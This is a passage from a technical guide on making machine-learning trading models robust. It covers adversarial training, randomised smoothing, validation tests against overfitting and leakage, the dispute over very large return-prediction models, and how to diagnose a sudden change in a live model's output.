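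The firm could instead wait until the forecast has stayed above 2 for ten seconds, so that an order cancelled after five seconds has no effect. But this model forecasts only the next ten seconds, so the initial forecast has expired by then.

Neither rule removes the jump from no position to a full one. The firm can remove it by letting the position grow with the forecast, say from zero at 2 basis points to 1,000 shares at 6. At a forecast of 2.1, the firm then buys 25 shares instead of 1,000, so the misleading order has very little effect. But the firm also earns less on good forecasts of moderate size. At a forecast of 4, it holds 500 shares instead of 1,000, which cuts its expected profit from $20 to $10 if trading costs 2 basis points.

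Smooth sizing doesn't make the forecast more stable. If a perturbation moves the forecast from +4 to −4, the firm still goes from buying 500 shares to selling 500, though that is half the change under the old rule. The firm also has to ignore very small adjustments, or it will pay the spread on each one.

### Averaging over several models

Averaging forecasts reduces the effect of noise as long as the models react to it differently. If noise typically moves each of ten models' forecasts by 1 basis point, and the models react independently, it typically moves the average by 1/√10, or about 0.32 basis points. Models trained on the same data are unlikely to be independent. If the correlation between each pair's reactions is 0.5, the average typically moves by about 0.74 basis points, and adding more models cannot reduce that below about 0.71.

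Averaging models is less effective against a deliberately chosen perturbation. The perturbations that Nehemya and colleagues computed on one network worked almost as well on the other two, so averaging those three would have helped very little. Combining models that use different features, computed by different code, is more promising.

The failure of one model affects the median forecast less than the average. If one forecast in ten jumps by 40 basis points, the average moves by 4 and the median hardly moves. But the median would also hardly move if that jump reflected real information. With either method, the firm has to build, run and validate ten models. The validator should search for perturbations that distort the combined forecast, because that forecast determines the orders.

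### Adversarial training for forecasts

In adversarial training, the firm searches for perturbations that mislead its model, adds the altered examples to the training data with their original answers, and retrains the model. This usually makes image models somewhat less accurate. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) trained two sizes of image network at several settings and found that greater robustness came with lower accuracy on unaltered pictures.

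The main test on a price forecaster is by Nehemya and colleagues (2021). When adversarial examples made up 40% of the retraining data, the attack's success rate fell from over 90% to around 70%, but accuracy on unaltered data also fell, from almost 70% to just under 60%. They concluded that retraining on adversarial examples is unsuitable for trading.

Both changes are larger than they look, because an attack with no effect would still have scored about 50%, and so would a model that guessed on the balanced test data. Measured from that baseline, retraining removed roughly half of the attack's effect and roughly half of the model's advantage over guessing. Nehemya and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic when they suggest that a model with just under 60% accuracy may be guessing at random.

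The experiment may overstate both how much retraining protects the model and how much useful accuracy it loses. The researchers tested the retrained model on the same perturbation they had trained it on, so an attacker who computed a new one might succeed more often than the 70% measured. If some of the original accuracy came from comparing block averages, as the last section suggested, the model may have lost accuracy that nobody could have turned into profit.

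### Adversarial training for hedging

Two newer studies report gains, but for models that hedge options. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a later date. A bank that has sold one loses money if the share rises far enough, so it buys some shares as protection and adjusts the number as the price moves. In deep hedging, a neural network learns how many shares to hold at each date by minimising the bank's risk over thousands of price paths, usually simulated.

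He, Sutter and Gonon (2025), in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, searched for altered price paths that would make such networks lose as much as possible, then trained the networks on those paths. They limited the total change across the whole set of paths, so the search could change some a lot and others hardly at all. They tested the networks on a million new paths from a standard simulation, the Heston model, in which volatility also varies at random, and scored them by their average loss in the worst outcomes.

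With only 5,000 training paths, adversarial training reduced this loss from 6.21 to 2.86. With 100,000 paths, the losses for the two training methods were almost identical, at 1.947 and 1.950. The best alteration size also fell, from 0.5 with 5,000 paths to 0.005 with 100,000. This suggests that the altered paths mainly made up for a shortage of data. Larger alterations during training made the networks perform worse on unaltered paths, as also happens with image models. Adversarial training also took about ten times as much computing.

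He and colleagues also tested their networks on the real prices of five companies between March 2020 and September 2021. They trained the networks on simulated paths, using either a single set of market parameters estimated from recent prices or parameters that varied across the range of estimates since 2008. The table shows the risk score for each company, where lower is better.

| Training | Apple | Amazon | Berkshire Hathaway | Google | Microsoft |
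| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed parameters, ordinary | 0.292 | 0.297 | 0.199 | 0.261 | 0.327 |
| Fixed parameters, adversarial | 0.252 | 0.241 | 0.169 | 0.240 | 0.189 |
| Varied parameters, ordinary | 0.305 | 0.301 | 0.241 | 0.380 | 0.269 |
| Varied parameters, adversarial | 0.308 | 0.315 | 0.244 | 0.397 | 0.278 |

Adversarial training improved results in all five cases with fixed parameters and slightly worsened them in all five with varied parameters. He et al. suggest that the older estimates no longer fitted the market. The 300 test windows overlap heavily and cover only about a dozen separate 30-day periods, so the small differences may be due to chance.

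In *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (October 2026), Schneider, Looser and colleagues studied markets that change over time. Their adversary could alter the price paths and give more weight to those on which the hedge lost the most. They simulated eight consecutive periods in which the share's average growth and volatility gradually shifted. They trained on the first five, chose the settings on the sixth and tested on the last two.

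In the final period, ordinary training gave an average loss of 8.99 in the worst outcomes. Reweighting alone reduced this loss to 8.13, and altering the paths alone reduced it to 7.81. The combined method reduced it to 7.27, 19.2% less than ordinary training. The average result was about 1% worse, −4.57 instead of −4.53, which is within the variation between training runs. In a second test, Schneider and colleagues fitted simulations to the same five companies' prices from 2008 to 2025. The combined method lowered risk in six of ten comparisons and made no difference in three. The test paths came from the fitted simulations, so this is weaker evidence than a test on the prices themselves.

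### Why hedging may differ from forecasting

In hedging, the right action is largely known. Suppose a bank has sold call options on 1,000 shares with a strike price of $100 and 30 trading days left. The shares trade at $100 and have a daily volatility of 2%. Under the standard Black-Scholes formula, the bank should hold roughly half of the shares, and a price move of 2 basis points should change that holding by less than one share. A network that reacts much more strongly is almost certainly wrong, so training it to react less makes it more accurate. No comparable formula exists for short-term price forecasts, where a move of 2 basis points may be the start of a real one.

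The two kinds of training also teach the model different things. Nehemya and colleagues altered the model's data but kept the old answer, so the model learned to ignore the change. In the hedging studies, the researchers treated the altered path as the real market and recalculated the bank's trading gains and the option's payoff from it, so the network learned to cope with a slightly different market. Neither hedging study tested a network that reads false prices while the real ones stay the same, so the improvements they report are not evidence of protection against a tampered feed.

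A firm can still try adversarial training on a forecasting model, especially if it has little data. It should start with small perturbations, compare profits after costs on untouched data, and compute a new attack on the retrained model.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is the only one of these remedies that comes with a general proof. The firm makes many copies of the current input, adds independent random noise to every number in each copy, runs the model on all of them, and takes the most common decision. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far the input can move before that decision can change. With two possible decisions, the limit is:

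R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p is the share of noisy copies that give the most common decision. Φ⁻¹(p) converts that share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If 60% of the copies give "buy" and 40% give "sell", Φ⁻¹(0.6) is about 0.25. If σ is 2 basis points, no change smaller than 0.5 basis points can flip the decision.

The earlier linear model, with 100 weights of 0.1 and a score 0.5 from the threshold, shows where this number comes from. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 on every input gives the score a standard deviation of 2, so the threshold is a quarter of a standard deviation away and about 60% of the noisy copies stay on the same side of it as the original. The formula does this calculation in reverse, using the share of copies that agree to find the distance to the threshold.

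Cohen and colleagues prove that, among all models with the same vote, no model is easier to flip than a linear one whose score falls fastest in the direction of the change. The bound therefore holds for any model, including one that uses rounding or decision trees, and no larger bound can be proved from the votes alone. Smoothing a model that is already linear changes none of its decisions.

### Why the guarantee is small for trading models

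The guarantee depends on how lopsided the vote is. This table uses noise of 2 basis points on each of 100 prices.

| Share of copies voting for the winner | Limit in standard deviations of the noise | Limit if only one price changes | Limit if all 100 prices change equally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 0.03 | 0.05 basis points | 0.005 basis points |
| 55% | 0.13 | 0.25 basis points | 0.025 basis points |
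| 60% | 0.25 | 0.5 basis points | 0.05 basis points |
| 75% | 0.67 | 1.3 basis points | 0.13 basis points |
| 90% | 1.28 | 2.6 basis points | 0.26 basis points |

Forecasts of short-term prices are usually weak, so most scores are close to the threshold compared with the effect of ordinary noise, and the noisy copies split almost evenly. Adding more noise doesn't solve this, because it also makes the vote closer. In the linear example, increasing the noise from 2 to 5 reduces the vote from 60% to 54% and leaves the limit at 0.5. A third option such as "hold" can shrink the guarantee further. The general formula for the limit is (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the top two decisions. If the vote is 40% "buy", 35% "hold" and 25% "sell", the limit is only 0.07 standard deviations of the noise.

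(Like a low flip rate, a lopsided vote shows only that a decision is stable, not that it is right.)

The values in the last column of the table are so small because the bound applies to the whole input. It limits the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each price. A single price can change by the full bound, but if 100 prices change equally, each can change by only a tenth of it.

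Suppose an attack like those in the last section changes each of 25 closing prices by 2 basis points, a change with a Euclidean length of 10 basis points. To guarantee that the attack can't flip a decision that won 60% of the vote, the firm would need to add noise of about 40 basis points to every price. A share with 1% daily volatility typically moves by only 5 basis points in a minute, so the noise would hide the pattern that the model is supposed to find.

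With other kinds of noise, the guarantee can cover a different set of price changes. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes asymmetric versions, which could, for example, allow larger changes in some prices than in others. The survey also covers negative results about smoothing.

Smoothing also reduces accuracy. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy pictures to help them recognise noisy copies. With light noise, their smoothed network classified 67% of photographs correctly, but with noise four times as strong it classified only 44% correctly. A much smaller drop would erase the advantage of a trading model that beats guessing by a few percentage points.

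The firm also has to run the model many times for each decision. When the vote is too close to identify the winner reliably, the procedure of Cohen and colleagues gives no decision. If the firm allows an error rate of one in a thousand and uses 100 copies, a true split of 60 to 40 would produce no decision about nine times in ten. With 1,000 copies the winner is almost always clear, but the guarantee is only about 0.13 standard deviations because the calculation allows for sampling error. A firm that trades fast may not have time for 1,000 runs, but a validator can still use smoothing offline to find decisions that have almost no guarantee.

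The firm can also use the vote to set the size of its position. Cohen and colleagues mention a later result that limits how fast the vote can change as the input changes. If 60% of the copies vote "buy", a change in the input one tenth as large as the noise's standard deviation can only move that share to between 56% and 64%. If the firm sets its position in proportion to the "buy" votes minus the "sell" votes, the position starts at 20% of its maximum and stays between 12% and 28%. The smallest change that could alter the majority can reduce the position no further than zero.

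### When the sharp move is the signal

These remedies can suppress the small, sharp moves that the model makes money from. In Lee's measurements of flickers, a half-tick change in the midpoint was often the first half of a real one-tick move. A filter that ignores the first half-tick removes the flickers, but it also delays the model's response to every real move that begins that way. Adversarial training can have the same effect if it teaches the model to give the same forecast before and after that half-tick.

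The usual reply is that the firm can keep the signal and put less money on it. Suppose half of the sudden jumps in a forecast reflect real information and half are false. Acting on a real jump earns 4 basis points after costs, and acting on a false one loses 2. Trading all of them at full size earns 1 basis point on average, while filtering them out earns nothing. At a quarter of the size, the firm still earns an average of 0.25 basis points of the full-size position, and it loses 0.5 instead of 2 on a false jump.

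This reply works only if the jumps are worth trading on average. In this example, the firm breaks even if one jump in three is real. If only one in five is real, it loses money at any trade size and should use the filter.

To find out which case applies, the firm can run the model on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same held-out data and compare profits after costs. This requires the original prices, so a filter should record everything it removes. The answer may also change if somebody starts causing false jumps on purpose, because the firm's past records will then overstate how many of the new jumps are real.

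## Testing whether an unexplained pattern carries real information

Before a model trades, the firm should test whether the model's unexplained signals carry real information. This requires ruling out the ways a worthless pattern can look good in historical data.

A validator can use six tests to check whether an unexplained pattern carries real information: searching for future data among the model's inputs, running the model on a period nobody has used, correcting for the number of models tried, repeating the work on placebo data, trying other assets and venues, and subtracting trading costs. The search for future data comes first because a leak would make every later result unreliable.

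### Looking for data from the future

Leakage occurs when a historical test gives the model data that a real trader would not have had yet. For example, a feed may stamp a record with the time of the trade even though it arrived a second later. A vendor may replace the first estimate of inflation with a figure revised months afterwards. A test that uses today's list of shares leaves out companies that have since gone bankrupt.

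One check catches most of these leaks. The validator picks a past moment, deletes every record that had not arrived by then, recomputes the features, and compares them with the ones in the historical test. Any feature that differs used data that had not yet arrived. A computer can repeat this for thousands of random moments.

The firm should leave a gap between the training and test data that is at least as long as the forecast period. Without a gap, if the model forecasts five minutes ahead and the test starts at 10:00, the correct answer for a training example from 9:58 comes from 10:03, which is inside the test period.

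Neither check catches leakage through people's choices. In *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) object to one such choice in a well-known model of the US stock market. The model has a penalty that keeps its weights small, and its builders preferred the penalty value that did best over the whole sample, which an investor in 1950 could not have identified.

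### One untouched test period

Before anyone builds the model, the firm should set aside a stretch of data that the developers can't access. The validator should then run the finished model on it once. If the developers see a poor result, adjust the model and test it again on the same data, they have used those data to build the model. A worthless model has a 5% chance of passing a test at the 5% level, but if the firm tries 20 independent worthless models on the same period, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

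The usual measure of success is the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return above the interest rate divided by the standard deviation of its returns. People normally quote it per year. A strategy that beats the interest rate by 6% a year, with a standard deviation of 12%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Guo and colleagues give 0.51 for holding the US stock market from 1931 to 2020.

A short test measures this ratio poorly. For moderate ratios, the standard error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of years, so after one year it is about 1. A strategy with a true ratio of 1 needs four years of data for that ratio to be two standard errors above zero. A strategy with a true ratio of 5, which only very fast strategies tend to reach, needs about 40 trading days. A month of untouched data can therefore provide some evidence about a high-frequency model, but almost none about one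 that trades monthly.

### The best of 1,000 worthless strategies

Suppose a firm tries 1,000 independent strategies on five years of data, and none of them has any predictive value. Their true Sharpe ratios are all zero, but the measured annual ratios scatter around zero with a standard error of 1/√5, or about 0.45. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best strategy will show an annual Sharpe ratio of about 3.24/√5, or 1.45, by luck alone, which is nearly three times the stock market's ratio.

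| Worthless strategies tried over five years | Average Sharpe ratio of the best one | Ratio that the best one exceeds 5% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 1.47 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 1.74 |
| 10,000 | 1.72 | 1.97 |

The best strategy's ratio should exceed the value in the last column. A ratio of 1.2 is good evidence if the firm tried one strategy, but no evidence if it tried 1,000.

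Counting the versions is hard because the total must include every abandoned one, even those a developer tried briefly and never recorded, and automated searches can try thousands overnight. But many versions are nearly the same model, which lowers the expected best result. If the returns of the 1,000 strategies all have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the best one averages about 1.02 instead of 1.45. A validator who can't establish how similar the versions were should use the stricter figure.

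This correction applies to the data the firm used to choose its winner. In the untouched period, the expected ratio of a winner with no predictive power is zero, so a drop from 1.45 to about zero suggests that the earlier result was luck.

### Placebo data

In a placebo test, the validator removes the signal from the data and runs the firm's whole procedure again. If the model does as well as before, its success came from something other than the signal.

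A validator can make placebo prices by keeping the size of every return, choosing its sign at random, and rebuilding the price series. Calm and turbulent periods stay where they were, but past prices no longer predict the direction of the next move. The validator might repeat this 100 times and count how many placebo results beat the real one. If the firm picked its model from 1,000 candidates, each placebo run must also pick the best of 1,000. That takes a lot of computing, but it corrects for the number of candidates without requiring an estimate of how similar they are.

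The validator can also leave the returns alone and replace the predictors. Guo and colleagues did this with the stock market model. For each forecast, they swapped the recent block of predictors for a block of the same length from a randomly chosen time. They repeated this 100 times, and about two thirds of the placebo runs had a higher Sharpe ratio than the run with the real predictors.

### The dispute over very large models

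The model comes from *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2024), which argues that models with more parameters than observations predict market returns better than simple ones. Its most striking version forecasts next month's return from only 12 months of data. It takes 15 variables, such as inflation and the ratio of dividends to prices, forms thousands of random weighted sums of them, and takes the sine and cosine of each sum. This produces 12,000 features, and a regression gives each one a weight. The working-paper version of the article credits much of the gain to a "remarkable ability to predict recessions".

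Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, shows what the regression does with so little data. Its forecast is a weighted average of the last 12 monthly returns, and a month gets more weight if its predictors resemble the current ones. Without a later rescaling step, the similarity between two months is approximately:

similarity = exp(−2d²)

Here d is the distance between the two months' predictor values. If last month is at a distance of 0.3 and a month half a year ago is at 0.9, their similarities are 0.84 and 0.20. The final weights also depend on how much the past months resemble each other. Predictors such as dividend ratios change slowly, so the latest months are nearly always the most similar, and the forecast follows recent returns, a pattern traders call momentum. When the predictors fluctuate more, the distances grow and the forecast shrinks. For example,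 doubling the distance from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers the similarity from 0.84 to 0.49.

Nagel then wrote the same idea as a simple rule. It takes a weighted average of past returns, with a weight of 12/78 on the latest, 11/78 on the one before it, and so on down to 1/78, and divides that average by the recent variance of the predictors. The rule had an information ratio of 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the 12,000-feature model. This ratio is like a Sharpe ratio for the part of the return that the market doesn't explain. Most of the larger model's excess return disappeared once Nagel controlled for the simple rule.

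Two placebo tests support this reading. In the first, Nagel added an artificial component to the returns that made them tend to reverse. The model still traded on momentum, and its information ratio fell to −0.19. That loss is only borderline significant, but a model that had learned the reversals should have made money. In the second, Nagel randomly flipped the signs of the shocks to each predictor. This removed much of the predictors' information about returns but preserved their slow movement and their calm and turbulent periods. The information ratio fell only slightly, from 0.255 to 0.228.

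In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, a reply first issued in July 2025, Kelly and Malamud maintain that the criticisms have little bearing on the theory or the findings. The November 2025 version, issued after Nagel's paper, repeats this. Kelly and Malamud had run their own placebo test, and according to Nagel, the model failed on their artificial predictors. But those predictors had constant volatility, so the placebo also removed the pattern that makes the model bet less at certain times. Nagel concedes that the sign-flipping test has the opposite limitation, because it preserves volatility, which may itself predict returns.

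So both placebo results can be right. The predictors' volatility matters to the profit, but it is disputed whether the model learned this from the data or would have behaved the same way on any data. The test with artificial reversals addresses this most directly, and its result supports Nagel.

Guo and colleagues add a reason to distrust improvement with size as evidence of real information. Suppose the predictors are worthless and a model with no penalty has γ features for each observation. In the standard theory, its error exceeds the unavoidable noise by a fraction of about 1/(γ − 1). This is 100% at two features per observation, 11% at ten, and 0.1% at a thousand. The error falls as the model grows because its forecast gets closer to a plain historical average, even though the predictors carry no information.

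Their results fit that account. With the preferred penalty and a constant term added to the regression, the model's trading returns had a correlation of 0.97 with the returns from trading on the average of the last 12 months. When they chose the penalty using only past data, the procedure picked the strongest available value in 48% of months. The 12,000 features then gave the model about as much flexibility as two or three ordinary parameters.

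Nagel finds that almost all the gains came before the 1970s, which matters more to an investor than the argument about learning. From 1975 to 2020, the version with the preferred penalty had a Sharpe ratio of 0.35, compared with 0.56 for holding the market.

Large models may still be useful. Nagel accepts that a related model of individual shares seems to find meaningful patterns, because it did much better with 360 months of training data than with 12. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) estimates a lower bound on how predictable returns really are, since a model with limited data will miss some of that predictability. A failed test therefore doesn't show that the data contain no predictable patterns, although a firm can't trade on patterns its model has missed.

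A more practical result, from Laguerre's *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026), is that such models can beat a forecast of zero only if the penalty exceeds a certain level and the signal is strong enough. The required strength rises when the relationship between predictors and returns drifts. If the signal weakens after training, extra features make the damage worse. Laguerre used the theory to set a minimum penalty for forecasting the US market, and reports substantial gains over a strategy that bets on short-term reversals. A validator can use the same reasoning to ask whether the model would still work if the signal were half as strong.

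### Other assets and venues

A pattern with a general cause should also appear in markets that the model never saw. For example, a network trained on pictures of American price charts can be applied to Tokyo charts without retraining, because the pictures show the shape of price movements, not the currency. The validator should freeze the model before testing and report every market tried. Otherwise, the validator could select markets where the pattern appears by chance.

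Testing a strategy on 20 shares over the same days gives less evidence than 20 independent tests if its returns on those shares are positively correlated. With a correlation of 0.3 between each pair, the 20 shares give about as much evidence as three independent tests. Testing the strategy in other years or countries adds more evidence.

Failure to transfer is weaker evidence, because a real pattern may exist in only one market. For example, one large broker might split its orders in a recognisable way on a single exchange, and a model could predict that broker's next order very well there but be useless elsewhere.

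Success in several markets can be misleading too. AQR's *Can Machines Time Markets?* (2024) reports that large models also helped time the bond market and a strategy of buying cheap shares and selling expensive ones. AQR is the investment firm where Kelly works, so it has an interest in the result. Even if the finding is correct, it wouldn't settle the dispute with Nagel, because a mechanical momentum rule can also make money in several markets.

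### Profit after costs

A pattern can pass every test so far and still be worthless. Bid-ask bounce is the clearest example. Suppose the $10 share with a one-cent spread trades once a minute. Each trade is equally likely to be a purchase at 5 basis points above the midpoint or a sale at 5 basis points below it, and the midpoint moves at random by a typical 10 basis points between trades.

The return from one trade to the next contains the midpoint's move and the bounce at both ends, so its variance is 10² + 5² + 5² = 150. The bounce in any one trade raises the return before it and lowers the return after it, or the reverse, so successive returns have a covariance of −5², or −25. Their correlation is −25/150, or about −0.17.

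A model that reads traded prices will learn to bet on reversals and get the direction right about 56% of the time. The pattern will hold up on untouched data and on other exchanges. The model will also do better on real prices than on placebo prices made by flipping the signs of returns, because flipping removes the bid-ask bounce. If the historical test assumes the firm can trade at the last traded price, betting against every move earns an average of 1.7 basis points per trade. At one trade a minute, that is an annual Sharpe ratio of about 44.

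In the real market the firm buys at the ask and sells at the bid. The midpoint moves at random, so each round trip loses the full spread of 10 basis points on average. (A market maker earns the spread, but doesn't need to forecast the bounce to do so.) If the validator retrains the model on midpoints, the pattern disappears.

The historical test should assume that the model buys at the ask and sells at the bid, using quotes from after a realistic delay, and it should subtract fees and price impact. The validator should then rerun the test with higher costs. If a model earns 1.2 basis points per trade before costs of 1.0, its net profit is 0.2 basis points, and a 20% increase in costs would eliminate that profit.

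### Why a fragile pattern can still be real

A pattern that a small perturbation can reverse may still carry real information, as order-book imbalance shows. If 900 shares are waiting at the bid and 100 at the ask, ordinary trading will probably use up the 100 first, so the price is more likely to rise than fall. A spoofer can reverse the imbalance with one large fake sell order, but this works only because genuine orders usually predict the next move.

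Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues formalized this idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) by defining usefulness and robust usefulness. Let y be +1 if the price rises and −1 if it falls, and let f be +1 if buy orders outweigh sell orders and −1 otherwise. The usefulness of f is the average of y × f. If f is right 60% of the time, its usefulness is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. Its robust usefulness is the same average after an adversary has made the worst permitted change to each input.

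Suppose the adversary can make f wrong at 10% of moments, chosen without regard to how well f predicts there. The average becomes 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1, or 0.08, so f is still useful. If the adversary can do this at 20% of moments, the average is −0.04, and Ilyas and colleagues would call f useful but non-robust. This worst case assumes that the adversary knows the next price move, which no spoofer does. On days without manipulation, the average stays at 0.2.

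### The retraining test

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether image networks rely on patterns of this kind. They trained a first network in the usual way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Then they gave each photograph a random new label and altered its pixels slightly until the first network classified it under that label. A photograph of a dog might now be labeled "cat", although a person would still see a dog.

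They trained a second network from scratch on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with the right labels. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. The visible content of the training pictures had almost nothing to do with their labels, so the network must have learned mainly from the tiny alterations, and what it learned also applied to ordinary photographs.

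The alterations might have added a trace of visible content, such as a faint outline of a cat. A second version of the test addressed this by giving all the images in a class, such as dogs, the same wrong label. A network that relied on visible content would then have learned the wrong answers, but the second network still scored 43.7%.

Commentators replicated and extended the experiment's results, but some disputed the interpretation. One objection was that the second network had merely copied what the first had learned, because the altered pixels carried that information. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed, but replied that fragile patterns were the only information available to copy.

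Other researchers question how widely the explanation applies, and Ilyas and colleagues note that a second network learns nothing from some adversarial perturbations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter standard, under which truly useful patterns should also let a network learn good general descriptions of images. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many fragile patterns are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers.

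A validator could adapt the test to prices with three separate periods:

1. Train model A on the first period, with the true price moves as answers.
2. For each window in the second period, toss a coin for "up" or "down", then change the prices or orders by a small, realistic amount until A gives that forecast. Discard windows where this fails, keeping equal numbers of each label, and discard the true answers.
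3. Train model B from scratch on the altered windows and the coin-toss labels.
4. Test B on unaltered data from the third period.

If B beats guessing, at least some of the fragile patterns in A predict prices. As a control, the validator should repeat the procedure with a version of A trained on placebo prices. B should then do no better than guessing. The test should use midpoints, or B may just learn the bid-ask bounce.

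This test is a proposal, not an established method, and it needs many forecasts when the signal is weak. If A is right 53% of the time, B may be right only 51% of the time, and it takes about 10,000 independent forecasts for 51% to be two standard errors above guessing. A failed test would therefore prove little. If the test succeeds, making the model less sensitive may remove some of its profit.

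### Artefacts

An artefact is a regular pattern that arises from the way an instrument or a calculation interacts with the world. It is neither information about value nor random noise. For example, the pitch of a train's horn falls as the train passes, although the horn itself doesn't change. It would be wrong to conclude that the horn had changed, but a listener who understands why the pitch falls can use it to calculate the train's speed.

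Market data contain many artefacts, such as bid-ask bounce and the false price moves that Lee found in combined US quotes, where updates from different exchanges arrive out of step. Both of these are regular enough for a model to learn, and they predict the next record in the feed. Their value to a trader depends on where they come from. A false half-tick in a slow feed can't earn money by itself, because nobody can trade at that price. But it may be a sign that the price on one exchange has already moved, and a fast enough firm might be able to use that.

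To look for artefacts, the validator can check whether the pattern still appears after replacing traded prices with midpoints, the combined feed with direct feeds, or one-minute records with records every 50 seconds, and after training a different type of model on the same data. A pattern that appears in all of these versions is less likely to come from any one of them. If it appears in only one, the firm should find out why before trading on it, even if it has passed the tests on untouched data, because a software update at the exchange could remove it overnight.

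### What explanation methods add, and where they mislead

There are several ways to try to explain a model's output. Attribution methods divide a forecast among the inputs. For example, imbalance might account for 0.6 basis points of the forecast and recent returns for 0.2. Another method is to shuffle the values of one input at a time and measure how much accuracy falls. A third is to fit a simple model that imitates the complicated one.

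These methods are good at finding mistakes. For example, if most of a forecast comes from a field that the exchange publishes only after the close, the validator has found a leak. The methods can also suggest a simpler competing model to test. Nagel's analysis turned 12,000 weights into 12 weights on past returns, which anyone could compare with an ordinary momentum rule.

Attributions are less reliable when inputs overlap, as when a model uses the same quantity measured over several windows. Suppose two such measures of imbalance are both 0.4. One model multiplies them by 1.5 and 0, and another by 10 and −8.5. Both models forecast 0.6, but attribution gives 0.6 and 0 in the first and 4.0 and −3.4 in the second. The second explanation is accurate, and it shows that the forecast will jump if the two measures diverge, but it doesn't mean that the models have learned different patterns in the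 market.

Shuffling inputs can also pair this morning's bid with yesterday's ask, creating an order book in which the bid is higher than the ask. The training data contained no such book, so the model's response to it reveals little about how the model will trade.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a model relies on patterns people can't perceive, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. If they are right, a supervisor who demands a readable explanation for every signal will get explanations that are partly wrong, because they leave out some of what drives the forecast.

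Even a faithful explanation describes the model, not the market. An attribution method will correctly show that the bounce model sells because the last price rose, and "the share had risen too far" sounds like a sensible reason to sell. To test such explanations, the validator can train a second model on placebo prices, produce explanations for both models, and ask an experienced trader to pick out the one from the model trained on real prices. If the trader can't, the explanation's plausibility is no evidence that the pattern is real.

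## Finding the cause when a live model suddenly changes its output

A model can pass every test before deployment and still change its output suddenly when live. In the first section's example, the forecast from the manufacturer's model dropped from +0.3 to −2.4 basis points at 10:42, and the model began to sell. The risk officer has to determine whether the cause is bad data, a model fault, manipulation or real news. The fastest checks should come first, because the model may still be trading.

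| Time | Check | What it mainly separates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seconds | Compare the live feed with a second feed | Bad data from the other three causes |
| Seconds | Replay the recorded inputs through the live model and its previous version | A software fault or a bad update from the other causes |
| Minutes | Move the input prices by one tick | A fragile output from a response to something larger |
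| Minutes | Run an independent model | A fault in one model from causes outside it |
| Minutes | Look at other exchanges and related assets | Real news from a cause confined to one firm or one order book |
| Hours or days | See whether the price move lasted | Real news from manipulation and temporary pressure |

### Checks that take seconds

A program can compare the two feeds as soon as the forecast jumps. If the main feed shows no buy orders and the second shows buy orders for 3,000 shares, the main feed is probably broken. If the feeds agree, bad data are unlikely, but spoofing is still possible. Real news is also possible even when a feed is broken.

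A replay needs a record of exactly what the model received, in the order it arrived, along with the model's version and any memory it carried. Data bought from the exchange afterwards are a poor substitute because they may include corrections and leave out delays. With such a record, the risk officer can run four replays.

| Replay | Result | Likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded inputs, live model | Anything other than −2.4 | Software around the model, or an incomplete record |
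| Recorded inputs, previous version | About +0.3 | The overnight retraining |
| Second feed's data, live model | About +0.3 | Bad data in the main feed |
| Recorded inputs without the sell orders that soon vanished, live model | About +0.3 | Those sell orders |

If the previous version gives a different forecast, the retraining caused the change, but the new version may still be right, since the firm presumably retrained the model to learn something new. If both versions sell, they may share an older fault. The last replay can show that the cancelled orders moved the forecast, but not that anyone meant to deceive, because honest traders also cancel orders often.

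### Checks that take minutes

A program can test the output under one-tick changes (jitter) by making perhaps 1,000 copies of the recent order book, randomly moving prices up or down by a tick while keeping the bid below the ask, and running the model on each copy. The officer should look at the forecasts as well as the decisions, because −2.4 is only 0.4 past the selling threshold and a small change in the forecast could reverse the decision. If most copies give forecasts near −2.4, the model is responding to something larger than a tick. If most give about +0.3, the output depended on one exact arrangement of prices, which is more typical of a fault.

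The jitter check can mislead in both directions. A one-tick move is sometimes the real signal, and jitter will hide it. An output change caused by a large fake order, or by a fault that gives one feature far too much weight, may persist under jitter and look like real information. The check also disturbs the inputs much more for low-priced shares, because a tick is a larger part of their price.

An independent model used to check the live one should have different features and code, and preferably a different data feed. If it also forecasts a fall, the live model is less likely to be faulty. Two models that both rely on order-book imbalance will make the same mistake when someone places a fake order, so their agreement does little to rule out spoofing. Disagreement doesn't prove a fault either, because the live model may have learned a pattern that the other hasn't.

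The officer should then check whether and when prices moved for the same share on other exchanges, its options, and the shares of competitors and suppliers. If the share fell on another exchange before the firm sent its first sell order, the firm didn't cause that fall. But a false price can spread between exchanges within a fraction of a second, because traders buy wherever a share is cheap and sell wherever it is expensive. And real news about one lost customer might not move any other company's shares.

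### Combining the clues

The officer can combine these results using Bayes' rule. They start with the odds that the cause is a fault rather than real information, then multiply those odds, for each clue, by how many times as likely the clue is under a fault as under real information.

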